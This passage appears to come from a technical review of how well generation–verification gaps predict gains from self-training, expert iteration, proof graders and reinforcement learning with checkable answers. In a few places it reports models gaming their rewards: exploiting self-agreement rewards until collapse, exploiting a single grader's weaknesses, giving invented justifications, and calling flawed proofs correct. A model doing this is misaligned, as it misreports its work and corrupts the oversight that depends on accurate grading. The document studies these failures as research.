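In practice, self-training stops producing gains much sooner. Song and colleagues ran several rounds on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The larger models stopped improving about as quickly as the smaller ones. On MATH, the gap took about four rounds to fall that far. When the 7-billion-parameter model judged answers by the probability it gave to "Correct", the gap nearly vanished after one round.

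The table uses the same FPR for every round, but selection removes the errors that the verifier can detect and leaves the ones it can't. Suppose a model can't detect a quarter of its wrong answers and accepts 80% of them, the same rate at which it accepts correct answers. It rejects all its other wrong answers, so its overall FPR is 0.2. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 24 of the 30 correct ones and 14 of the 70 wrong ones, and accuracy rises to 63% as before. In the second round, all the remaining errors are ones it can't detect, so it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate and accuracy stays at 63%.

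Before training, the two verifiers have the same TPR, FPR and J, and the same 33-point gap. A forecaster who measured any of these would predict the next round correctly in both cases, but could not tell which model was about to stall.

One way to find out might be to have the model judge the same answer again. If it accepts a wrong answer once and rejects it the next time, further rounds can still remove that answer. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models judge the same answers 64 times each, and the larger models' verdicts on most answers hardly varied. This fits the second example better than the first, because a model that accepts a wrong answer once will probably accept it again.

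The loops also narrowed the range of problems the models could solve. As training went on, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. Suppose a model gets a problem right 10% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer, which it accepts twice as often as the right one. Training on accepted answers then halves the odds of a correct answer in each round. After three rounds, the model is right 1.4% of the time, and its pass@10 has dropped from 65% to 13%. Its average accuracy can still rise if it improves enough on other problems.

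A further experiment supports this explanation. Pass@k at large k still fell when Qwen-1.5 72B selected the 7-billion-parameter model's answers, but not when an answer key selected them. A stronger verifier was not enough to prevent the decline if it still accepted some wrong answers.

Reliable checking doesn't keep the gains from shrinking, however. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) ran self-training four times in a domain where checking takes almost no effort, and measured a ceiling on what the solver could reach with the verifier's help. On the easier problems, this ceiling rose by 7.2 in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the harder ones, it rose by 5.1 and then 2.8. The gains shrank on both sets in all four runs.

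Self-training can also leave a model worse than it was at the start. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work that rewarded models for agreeing with their own majority answer, a method close to one *STaR* had suggested. Accuracy and the quality of the rewards both improved at first. With prolonged training, the models learned to exploit the reward and their performance suddenly collapsed, which a forecast based on the early rounds would have missed.

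### Predicting the end of a run

The bound covers a single round. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to describe a whole run with two equations. They measure ability by uncertainty, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an answer, so lower is better. Solver uncertainty, Us, is the average for an ordinary answer. Verifier uncertainty, Uv, is the average for an answer that the model selects from 16 attempts by discarding those it scores poorly and keeping the most probable of the rest, with an adjustment for length. The gap is G = Us − Uv, and the two quantities change according to

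dUs/dt = −α(kG − b)

dUv/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t is training time in epochs, or passes through the training problems. The coefficients α and β set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, k sets how strongly the gap drives them, and b allows improvement to stop before the gap reaches zero. Sun and colleagues assume that the solver improves faster, so α is greater than β. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

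dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b)

The gap therefore shrinks exponentially towards b/k. With G₀ as the starting gap, solver uncertainty follows the same curve towards its own limit:

Us(t) = Us(∞) + [α/(α − β)] × (G₀ − b/k) × e^(−k(α − β)t)

The total improvement over the run is the fall in Us, which equals α/(α − β) times the amount by which the starting gap exceeds b/k. If the verifier never improves, β is zero and the solver gains that excess. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, the solver gains twice the excess, and if the verifier improves 80% as fast, the solver gains five times the excess. This multiplier can't be inferred from the starting gap, so measuring the gap before training isn't enough to forecast the total improvement.

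In these equations, a larger starting gap leads to a better final solver, but the size of the effect depends on whether the starting solver or the starting verifier is held fixed. If two solvers start equally good and one has a better verifier, each extra unit of gap lowers that solver's final uncertainty by α/(α − β). Sun and colleagues make this comparison in their proof, and it is sensible. If the verifiers start equally good and one solver is worse, each extra unit of gap lowers the worse solver's final uncertainty by β/(α − β). The equations therefore predict that the worse solver will overtake the better one, which is hard to believe.

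Real models differ in both their starting gap and their starting uncertainty. Sun and colleagues report that Microsoft's Phi models started with smaller gaps than the Llama models but still finished with lower uncertainty, because they had started with lower uncertainty. The starting gap helps predict how much a model will gain, but it is a poor guide to which model will end up best.

The theory describes the data well. Exponential curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty in the paper's main example, Phi-4-mini on GSM8K and MATH. Adding the gap's previous value significantly improved the prediction of its next change in only one of 16 tests, though with so few checkpoints these tests could easily have missed an effect.

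It is less convincing as a forecast. Training minimises verifier uncertainty, so uncertainty would probably decline smoothly whether or not the gap was driving the decline. Uncertainty is also only a proxy for accuracy. In most runs the two had a strong negative correlation, stronger than −0.96 on GSM8K. For Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, however, the correlation was about +0.17, so falling uncertainty did not go with rising accuracy. In some MATH runs, accuracy began to fall after several epochs while uncertainty kept falling. According to the paper, this probably happened because the models were learning from wrong answers to which they gave high probability.

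Sun and colleagues wanted to predict the end of a run from its first few epochs. But the curves they report for the training problems and, separately, for test problems use all ten epochs, so they already include the end of the run.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose accuracy starts at 30% and approaches 50%, closing a fifth of the remaining distance in each epoch. Three evenly spaced measurements are enough to work out the limit of an exponential curve, provided they are exact. If the last measurement is off by half a point, the forecast changes as follows:

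| Epochs observed | Share of total gain already made | Forecast if last score is half a point low | Forecast if half a point high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 42% | 83% |
| 4 | 59% | 47% | 55% |
| 10 | 89% | 49% | 51% |

An error of half a point is realistic, since the reported spread in Sun and colleagues' final accuracies ranges from about 0.1 to 0.9 points. More measurements would help, but after two epochs the curve has barely begun to flatten, and the limit has to be estimated from that flattening. The forecast therefore becomes reliable only when most of the run is over.

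The paper also contains a small test of whether better verification leads to larger gains. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. They measured how this changed the accuracy of the selected answers before any training, and then how much more the solver improved than it had under self-training alone:

| Model and problem set | Change in accuracy of selected answers | Extra gain by the solver |
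|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | +5.9 points | +0.6 points |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | +1.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | +1.0 points | +2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | −1.6 points | −1.2 points |

Changes in selection roughly predicted the direction of the solver's change, and the solver got worse only in the one case where selection did. They didn't predict the size of the change, since the largest improvement in selection produced a smaller gain than an improvement one-sixth as large. Four cases can't settle much, and the new answers brought in another model's knowledge as well as better selection.

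### What self-training draws out

Self-training without an answer key can improve a model even though it brings in no new information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain this as "sharpening" in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They argue that a model already assigns higher probability to good answers but can't easily find them when it writes one word at a time, and that training makes them easier to produce.

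One source of a generation–verification gap is that finding a model's most probable answer can be extremely hard in general, whereas scoring a given answer takes little compute. Suppose a model starts a solution with method A 60% of the time and with method B 40% of the time. After A, it finishes in one of ten equally likely ways. After B, it finishes the same way 90% of the time. The most probable complete solution uses B and has a probability of 36%, while each solution that uses A has a probability of 6%. If the model always takes the most likely next step, it starts with A and never reaches the most probable solution, even though that solution's probability is easy to compute once someone has found it.

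The simplest way to sharpen a model is to sample many answers to each problem, keep the one with the highest probability, and train on it. How many samples this takes depends on a coverage coefficient, the average over problems of

1 / (probability of the model's most probable answer)

If that probability is 50% on nine problems and 0.1% on a tenth, the coefficient is about 102, and the tenth problem accounts for nearly all of it. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed by any method that only samples and scores answers grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient. Sampling and imitation come close to that minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely answers can need far fewer samples if the set of possible models has a helpful structure.

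Coverage in this sense concerns the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. The theory guarantees that training will make the model produce that answer more often, but experiments have to test whether accuracy rises.

Huang and colleagues sampled up to 50 answers per problem from seven models on mathematics, logic and science questions, and kept the one the model assigned the highest probability. This method beat a single random sample for every model on every task. For each model, it also beat the stronger baseline of always choosing the most likely next word on at least one task, but not necessarily on the others. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

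Training on the selected answers then made part of the improvement permanent. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy rose by a relative 19% on MATH, 12% on a set of logic questions and 2% on GSM8K. These figures probably overstate the typical gain, because Huang and colleagues chose combinations of model and task where selection had already looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

In some cases, sampling more answers made the results worse. GPT-3.5 gave higher probability to short answers on GSM8K, so selection favoured solutions that skipped the reasoning. For weaker models, probability sometimes did not reliably indicate correctness. Both problems are visible before training, so a forecaster can test for them with little compute by having the current model select from many of its own answers. The accuracy of those selections then serves as the forecast for the accuracy of the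 successor's single attempts.

If the scoring method never changes, that accuracy is also roughly the ceiling, no matter how many rounds follow. The successor could exceed it only if training also improved the scoring, as Sun and colleagues assume when they set β above zero. Song and colleagues used the updated model as the verifier in each round, but the gap still closed within a few rounds, so any improvement in checking was too small to keep it open.

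A developer can try to reopen the gap by training the verifier as well. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) shows a model the reference solution to a problem, which helps it find the flaws in a plausible wrong answer. It then trains the model to find such flaws without the reference. The solver trained with this verifier's feedback kept improving past the point where ordinary RLVR levels off. The reference solutions are new information, and a gap measured before the verifier was trained would not have included their effect.

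## Expert iteration and trained graders

A model that judges its own answers soon runs out of errors it can detect. Board games avoid this problem because the rules determine who won, so expert iteration can train a program to imitate the moves it finds by searching ahead. If the training works, the current model's performance with search predicts its successor's performance without search.

### Learning from search in board games

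Anthony and colleagues tested the idea on Hex, in which two players place stones on a grid of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Each training round had four steps:

1. The current neural network played against itself, which supplied a varied set of positions.
2. A search studied each position and estimated how good the possible moves were.
3. A new network learned to predict the search's preferences from the position alone.
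4. The new network guided the next search towards promising moves.

For every move, the search simulated 10,000 continuations of the game to a win or a loss, and it ran more simulations of the moves that had led to wins.

In an early test, a network trained on 400,000 positions won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, so the search's strength almost exactly predicted the network's. When the researchers used that network to guide the search, the guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided one. An unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. Later in training, networks playing without any search comfortably beat the searches from earlier rounds.

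The preview was far too optimistic in Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used essentially the same method. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but its network alone was rated only 3,055. With a gap that large, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

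After 40 days of training, the network without search was still weaker than a smaller network with search had been after 36 hours in a previous run. By then, the smaller network had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Lee's rating was 3,739, nearly 700 points above the larger network without search. The comparison is rough because the runs differed in network size and thinking time, but the gap is large.

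A likely reason is that Go often depends on reading long sequences of moves, which a network can't fully do in one pass however long it trains. The preview should be accurate when search finds patterns that the network can learn to recognise, and inaccurate when every new position needs fresh calculation.

### From moves to written solutions

A language model is less limited in this respect, because it can write out intermediate steps before it answers. In 2023, Singh and colleagues applied a simple version of expert iteration to Google's PaLM 2 models. Repeated sampling replaced the game search, and an answer key or tests replaced the rules. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 problems from MATH, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 coding tasks. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate, and trained a fresh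 copy of the original model on them.

The larger PaLM 2 model scored 41.0% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so updating the solver between rounds added only 1.6 points. That gain may be partly noise, since another experiment in the same paper gave slightly lower accuracy with 4,000 training questions than with 2,000.

Here, voting before training predicted the trained model's accuracy fairly well. The most common of the model's 64 answers to each test problem was correct on 44.0% of the problems, two points above what the trained model later achieved with a single answer. The vote predicted a gain of about 8 points, and training produced a gain of 6.3. The trained model's own vote reached 48.8%, which would be the prediction for further training.

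On coding, most of the gain came in the first round. The second round made the model worse on new problems, even as it kept improving on the training problems. Singh and colleagues suspect it overfitted to the small training set. A forecast that uses pass@k as the preview can predict a small gain but not a decline, because pass@k is never lower than pass@1.

In the same study, accuracy on MATH rose most on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. With 32 attempts, a model almost always finds at least one correct solution to such problems. Pass@k also improved at every k the researchers tried. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that an answer key kept pass@k from falling at large k.

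### Formal proofs

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, so its checks are about as reliable as the rules of a game. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean. Its network suggests next steps and estimates how many remain, and a tree search explores the suggestions.

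A prover needs a large supply of different problems, whereas a board game always starts from the same position. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. The model correctly translated only 60% of a sample of Olympiad problems, but a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Training gave priority to problems that the system solved only some of the time, and allowed more search on problems where it had recently failed. The network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs.

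This training used about 80,000 TPU days (a TPU is Google's AI chip). By the end, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 simulations each. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search. Using their performance with search to predict the final model's would therefore have given too low an estimate, whereas in Go the estimate was too high. Each round of training improves the next search, so performance with search predicts the next round better than it predicts the end of a long run.

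Part of this efficiency may come from doing more work in each step. *Reap* (2026) describes a lightweight Lean prover that made up to 32 independent searches for each of 244 competition problems. Across three checkpoints, reinforcement learning raised the share it solved from 62.3% to 78.3% and then to 79.9%. The search trees became much smaller, but the steps became longer and combined more operations. AlphaProof's training also rewards proofs with fewer steps, so counting simulations may exaggerate how much less work its later versions needed.

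The fully trained AlphaProof still benefited from more computation on each problem:

| Method and average computation per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is an American undergraduate competition, and the IMO set has no geometry problems. For the extra training, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on these and the original problem.

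These figures allow a rough test of the preview. Between the first two rows, each tenfold increase in search added 4 to 4.5 points. Extrapolating that trend to longer searches would have predicted all four results from extra training to within about three points, which is quite close. However, the trend is based on only two measurements, and the paper reports no searches that long.

The supply of problems can also change as the solver improves. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a second model writes new problems based partly on how hard the solver found earlier ones. A formal checker judges the solver's attempts, and both models train on the results. A preview measured on the original problems could miss gains that come from the new ones.

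### Training a grader for proofs

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. A developer training a model on such proofs needs a grader, and the grader can make mistakes. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver and a grader that improve in turns.

Models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws, so the researchers trained a grader. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0. The grader had to describe any problems in a proof and then score it, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for scores close to the mathematicians'.

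A grader can still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. So the mathematicians also scored the grader's written analyses, and the researchers used these scores to train a "meta-verifier", which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Adding its judgment to the grader's reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the grader's scores less accurate. That improvement may be somewhat inflated, because the same meta-verifier supplied part of the reward and measured the result. Kong and colleagues use a similar check to train their own proof grader. A second model gives the grader's analysis full credit for an exact match, partial credit for a weaker match and no credit for a wrong verdict.

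The finished grader then rewards the solver. Shao and colleagues found that a solver asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when the separate grader could easily find flaws. They therefore made the solver's assessment of its own proof part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high when the solver's own score matches the grader's and the meta-verifier accepts the solver's reasons. A correct proof that the solver recognises as correct can earn 1. A worthless proof earns up to 0.24 if the solver explains what is wrong with it, and nothing if the solver claims it is correct. The solver gains from admitting failure, but gains much more from finding and fixing the flaw before it finishes.

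As the solver improves, the grader needs new examples to learn from. Asking mathematicians to label them is slow, and becomes slower as the errors become subtler. Shao and colleagues replaced this work with extra checking:

1. The grader analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw, also several times, and a majority vote decides whether the report is valid.
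3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no valid flaw turns up, it gets a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to mathematicians.

A made-up example shows why both kinds of checking are necessary. Suppose a single analysis has a 10% chance of catching a subtle flaw. Then 64 independent analyses will catch it at least once 99.9% of the time. But if each analysis also has a 5% chance of reporting a flaw that isn't there, 96% of correct proofs will receive at least one false alarm. A meta-verifier that dismisses 95% of false alarms reduces this to 15%, and also requiring two reports that survive this check reduces it to about 1%, while still catching nearly all the flawed proofs.

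The calculation assumes that each analysis has some chance of catching the flaw. If the grader never detects a certain kind of flaw, more analyses won't help, and the next grader will learn to accept proofs that contain it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no figure. In the last two rounds, these labels replaced human ones entirely.

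The resulting model fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, rather than the model's own grader. The scores depended on a large search, which started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then improved the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Without that search, DeepSeekMath-V2 still beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but DeepSeek's own grader judged those proofs.

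### When the grader improves too

*DeepSeekMath-V2* includes no comparison with a solver trained against a fixed grader, so we can't tell from its scores how much retraining the grader helped. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) makes this comparison in a system where a solver and a verifier normally train together. Freezing the verifier lowered the solver's pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 18.2% to 9.8%, and its pass@16 from 47.0% to 28.8%. Scores also fell on the other four benchmarks. The frozen verifier made more and more mistakes as the solver changed.

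AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the consistency across benchmarks suggests a real effect.

A frozen verifier does less harm when it only provides feedback and doesn't determine the reward. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, a frozen verifier criticises the solver's drafts, but the reward depends on whether the final answer matches a known one. Training with this feedback raised accuracy after the last revision by 33% in relative terms. It also raised the accuracy of first drafts by about 30%, so the solver learned to write better drafts rather than just relying on the feedback to fix them. As with search, improvements that first came with help later appeared without it.

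When the grader supplies the reward itself, how often a developer can improve it becomes important. Compare two imaginary graders that accept every correct answer. The first rejects 80% of wrong answers but never improves, so it misses the same kinds of error every time. The second rejects only 50%, but the developer retrains it after each round so that it catches half of the errors that remain. If the solver starts at 30% and learns perfectly from the accepted answers, its accuracy changes as follows:

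| | Accurate grader, never retrained | Weaker grader, retrained every round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% |
| After round 1 | 68% | 46% |
| After round 2 | 68% | 63% |
| After round 3 | 68% | 77% |
| After round 4 | 68% | 87% |

Before training, the generation–verification gap is 38 points with the first grader and 16 points with the second. These gaps correctly predict which solver will gain more in the first round, but not the final order. The grader's current accuracy matters most for a forecast one round ahead, while how often it is retrained can matter more over a longer run. Models are often released after several rounds, so a single measurement of verification ability will tend to understate their gains if the grader keeps improving.

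Retraining doesn't always need human labels. *RemoteZero* (2026), which trains models to reason about geographical images, uses an outside verifier only in the first stage. After that, a frozen copy of each round's solver becomes the verifier for the next round. Retraining this way needs little outside supervision, but the new verifier may miss the same errors that the solver makes.

A newer grader can also be worse than the old one. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) replaces a verifier only if the new one wins more held-out comparisons than it loses and doesn't fall too far behind on any existing type of comparison. AlphaGo Zero similarly required a new player to beat the current one before replacing it.

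The developer can also use a better grader from elsewhere. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes how the Chinese company trained its M3 model to write proofs. MiniMax used leading outside models as graders instead of copying DeepSeek's method, mainly because its own earlier models weren't good enough at verification. It ran three differently configured graders on each proof and kept the lowest score. In an earlier attempt with a single grader, the solver had learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses, so MiniMax now prioritized avoiding false positives over average accuracy.

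M3 passed the human gold-medal threshold on problems from the 2025 IMO and the 2026 US olympiad with a further search procedure at test time. A forecaster who had tested only how well MiniMax's previous models verified proofs would probably have expected much less.

MiniMax also used the outside graders' verdicts and error reports to train M3 to verify proofs, giving most of the reward for finding the right errors. The next model could therefore start with a much better grader of its own. To predict such gains, a forecaster would have to measure how many more of the newest solver's wrong proofs the new grader catches than the old one. It would also help to know how long the developer took to train the new grader, and whether the developer could use a better one from outside.

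## Reinforcement learning from checkable answers

If the answer to a competition problem is known to be 117, a short program can check a strong model's attempt as reliably as a weak one's, whereas a trained grader has to improve as the solver improves. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which produced DeepSeek-R1's large gain on AIME, relies on such checkers. They make some mistakes, which can spoil training, but with a good checker the next round of training is limited mainly by which correct answers the current model can sometimes produce.

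### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Each update has four steps:

1. The current model writes a group of answers to one problem (16 in the case of DeepSeek-R1).
2. The checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group average to get that answer's "advantage".
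4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, with a cap on how far a single update can go.

The standard formula for step 3 is

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rarer.

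If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. (It also learns nothing if all 16 are correct.) For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^16. Larger groups help, but they can't rescue a model that almost never succeeds:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 16 attempts | Chance of a success in 64 attempts |
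|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.64% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 99.9% |

With a training set of 1,000 problems and a group of 16 attempts at each, a model that solves each problem once in 10,000 attempts gets one or two useful groups from a full pass through the set, while a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts gets about 150. Both models would usually score zero on a 30-problem benchmark with one attempt per problem, so a forecaster needs far more attempts to tell them apart.

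The training objective often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write it as

expected reward / c − divergence from the starting model

where a smaller c makes the reward count for more. By a standard result, the best possible model under this objective multiplies the odds of a correct answer to each problem by e^(1/c). With c at 0.2, that factor is about 148. A model that starts at 1% would reach 60%, one that starts at 1 in 10,000 would reach only 1.5%, and one that starts at zero would stay there.

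In theory, RLVR with a perfect checker raises the success rate on every problem the model can ever solve, and pass@k rises for every k. In practice, this doesn't always happen, because training samples only a few answers to each problem and updates the same parameters for all problems.

### The coverage principle

Pre-training may help RLVR mainly by giving some probability to good answers, which training can then build on. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this idea precise by comparing the model with a reference, such as the distribution of answers in its training data. For a number N, they define a coverage profile:

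Cov(N) = share of the reference's answers that the model is at least N times less likely to write

A lower value is better. Suppose the reference produces a certain proof half the time and the model produces it once in 2,000 attempts. The ratio is 1,000, so the proof counts as missing for a developer who can run 100 attempts, but not for one who can run 10,000.

Best-of-N samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value of their coverage measure is necessary and sufficient for this method to succeed. They claim less for GRPO, where researchers think some form of coverage is necessary but understand its role less well. Their measure differs from the coverage coefficient in Huang and colleagues' theory of self-training, because that coefficient concerns the model's most probable answer, whether or not the answer is right.

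Pre-training is usually measured by the average error in predicting the next word. This average can hide poor coverage, because coverage depends on rare answers. On a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that a model's average fit to the data could keep improving while its coverage got worse, and that coverage predicted pass@N better than average fit did when N was large. A better next-word predictor can therefore be a worse starting point for RLVR. Computing coverage requires the exact probabilities in a model's training data, which nobody knows, so in practice a forecaster has to use pass@k at large k instead.

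Clay and colleagues tested how much the starting probability matters by training models to produce one exact line of film dialogue. The checker rewarded the complete line and gave no credit for coming close:

| Model | Produced the line before RL | Produced the line after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

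These models differ in more than their starting probability, so the researchers also changed that probability within each model. After some training on the line, Qwen3-8B produced it 43% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised that rate to 100%. After training that suppressed the line, none of the four models recovered it.

The starting probability didn't fully determine how much training helped, though. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved one AIME problem in 3.9% of attempts, slightly more often than Qwen2-7B produced the film line, yet the same kind of all-or-nothing reward raised its success rate only to 10.2%. At 3.9%, a group of 16 attempts would contain a success nearly half the time, so a total lack of rewards can't explain the small gain.

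Partial credit removed much of the limit. When a second model also rewarded any of five intermediate results, success on the AIME problem reached 92.2%, because attempts with wrong final answers could now earn different rewards. The researchers built this reward around the known solution to a single problem, and doing the same for thousands of problems would be hard. Still, a forecaster who knows only that a task is checkable lacks important information if the checker can also recognise progress.

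### Whether training finds new solutions

If RLVR can only make existing solutions more likely, the current model's coverage limits what its successor can solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current methods work this way. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

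Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and after training it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 2% to 60%. But the base model's pass@k exceeds 60% at 46 attempts and reaches 99% at 256, while the trained model's stays at 60%. Yue and colleagues saw a milder version of this in one training run, where pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% and pass@256 fell.

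A model given hundreds of attempts might guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the base model solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K and for five of six on AIME. The pattern also appeared in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is close to impossible. Guessing probably isn't the main explanation, although six AIME problems is a very small sample.

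Their stronger claim, that the base model already contained the trained model's lines of reasoning, has less evidence behind it. In one test, the base model assigned quite high probability to the trained model's answers, but the test covered only two AIME problems.

Even if the base model's pass@256 is a ceiling on the trained model's accuracy, it predicts that accuracy poorly. Yue and colleagues trained the same base model with six reinforcement learning algorithms, and every trained version's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. But for Singh and colleagues' PaLM 2 model, a majority vote over the base model's answers came within about two points of the trained model's accuracy. A majority vote solves a problem only if the right answer is the model's most common one, while pass@256 requires only one success in 256 attempts.

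*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* suggests that the narrowing depends on what happened before reinforcement learning. The researchers pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model and tried different kinds of post-training on checkpoints saved along the way. On GSM8K, applying reinforcement learning directly to a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Training on worked solutions first greatly increased pass@32, and reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 further but slightly reduced pass@32. The researchers suspect that the worked solutions had left less for the model to discover.

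This doesn't fully explain the earlier result. Yue and colleagues also applied RLVR directly to base models in their mathematics experiments, and the base models still overtook the trained ones. The number of attempts may account for part of the difference, since 32 is near the low end of the range where the curves crossed in their tests. The base models' pre-training may also have included many worked solutions, which would blur the distinction.

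### Combining known skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR can create new skills by combining old ones. They invented functions that transform strings of text, so the model could not have seen the problems before. The model first learned to apply single functions such as f and g. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one function to the result of another, in combinations it had never seen. The ability carried over to longer chains than any in training, and to a different task whose basic skills the model already knew. Training the model to imitate the same data had none of these effects.

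In a companion post, Yuan and colleagues reply that the pass@k argument holds only for tasks where the base model already has a decent pass@k, which leaves training little to discover. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports similar evidence from an artificial system of rewriting rules. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Training only on accepted answers helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

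Training on short problems can teach a model to solve much longer ones. Suppose a model gets each step right half the time, including the choice of what to do next. It solves 25% of two-step problems but only 0.1% of ten-step problems. If training on two-step problems raises its success rate per step to 90%, and the improvement carries over to longer problems, it will solve 35% of ten-step problems without having received a reward on any of them. Sixteen attempts at each ten-step problem before this training would have given little hint of the improvement.

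However, the training problems have to require combining skills. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on single functions improved the model's performance on those functions but did not teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics. Models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each of two separately trained skills but almost always failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks transfers better to the individual skills than the reverse.

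Researchers disagree more about how much help a model needs to start combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had all the required skills gained nothing from reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The same reinforcement learning produced large gains after the model had seen some two-part examples in supervised training. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested chains of four string functions. Reinforcement learning without a warm-up left accuracy below 3%. A warm-up on combined problems raised it to about 40%, and further reinforcement learning raised it to about 50%, with half the training budget.

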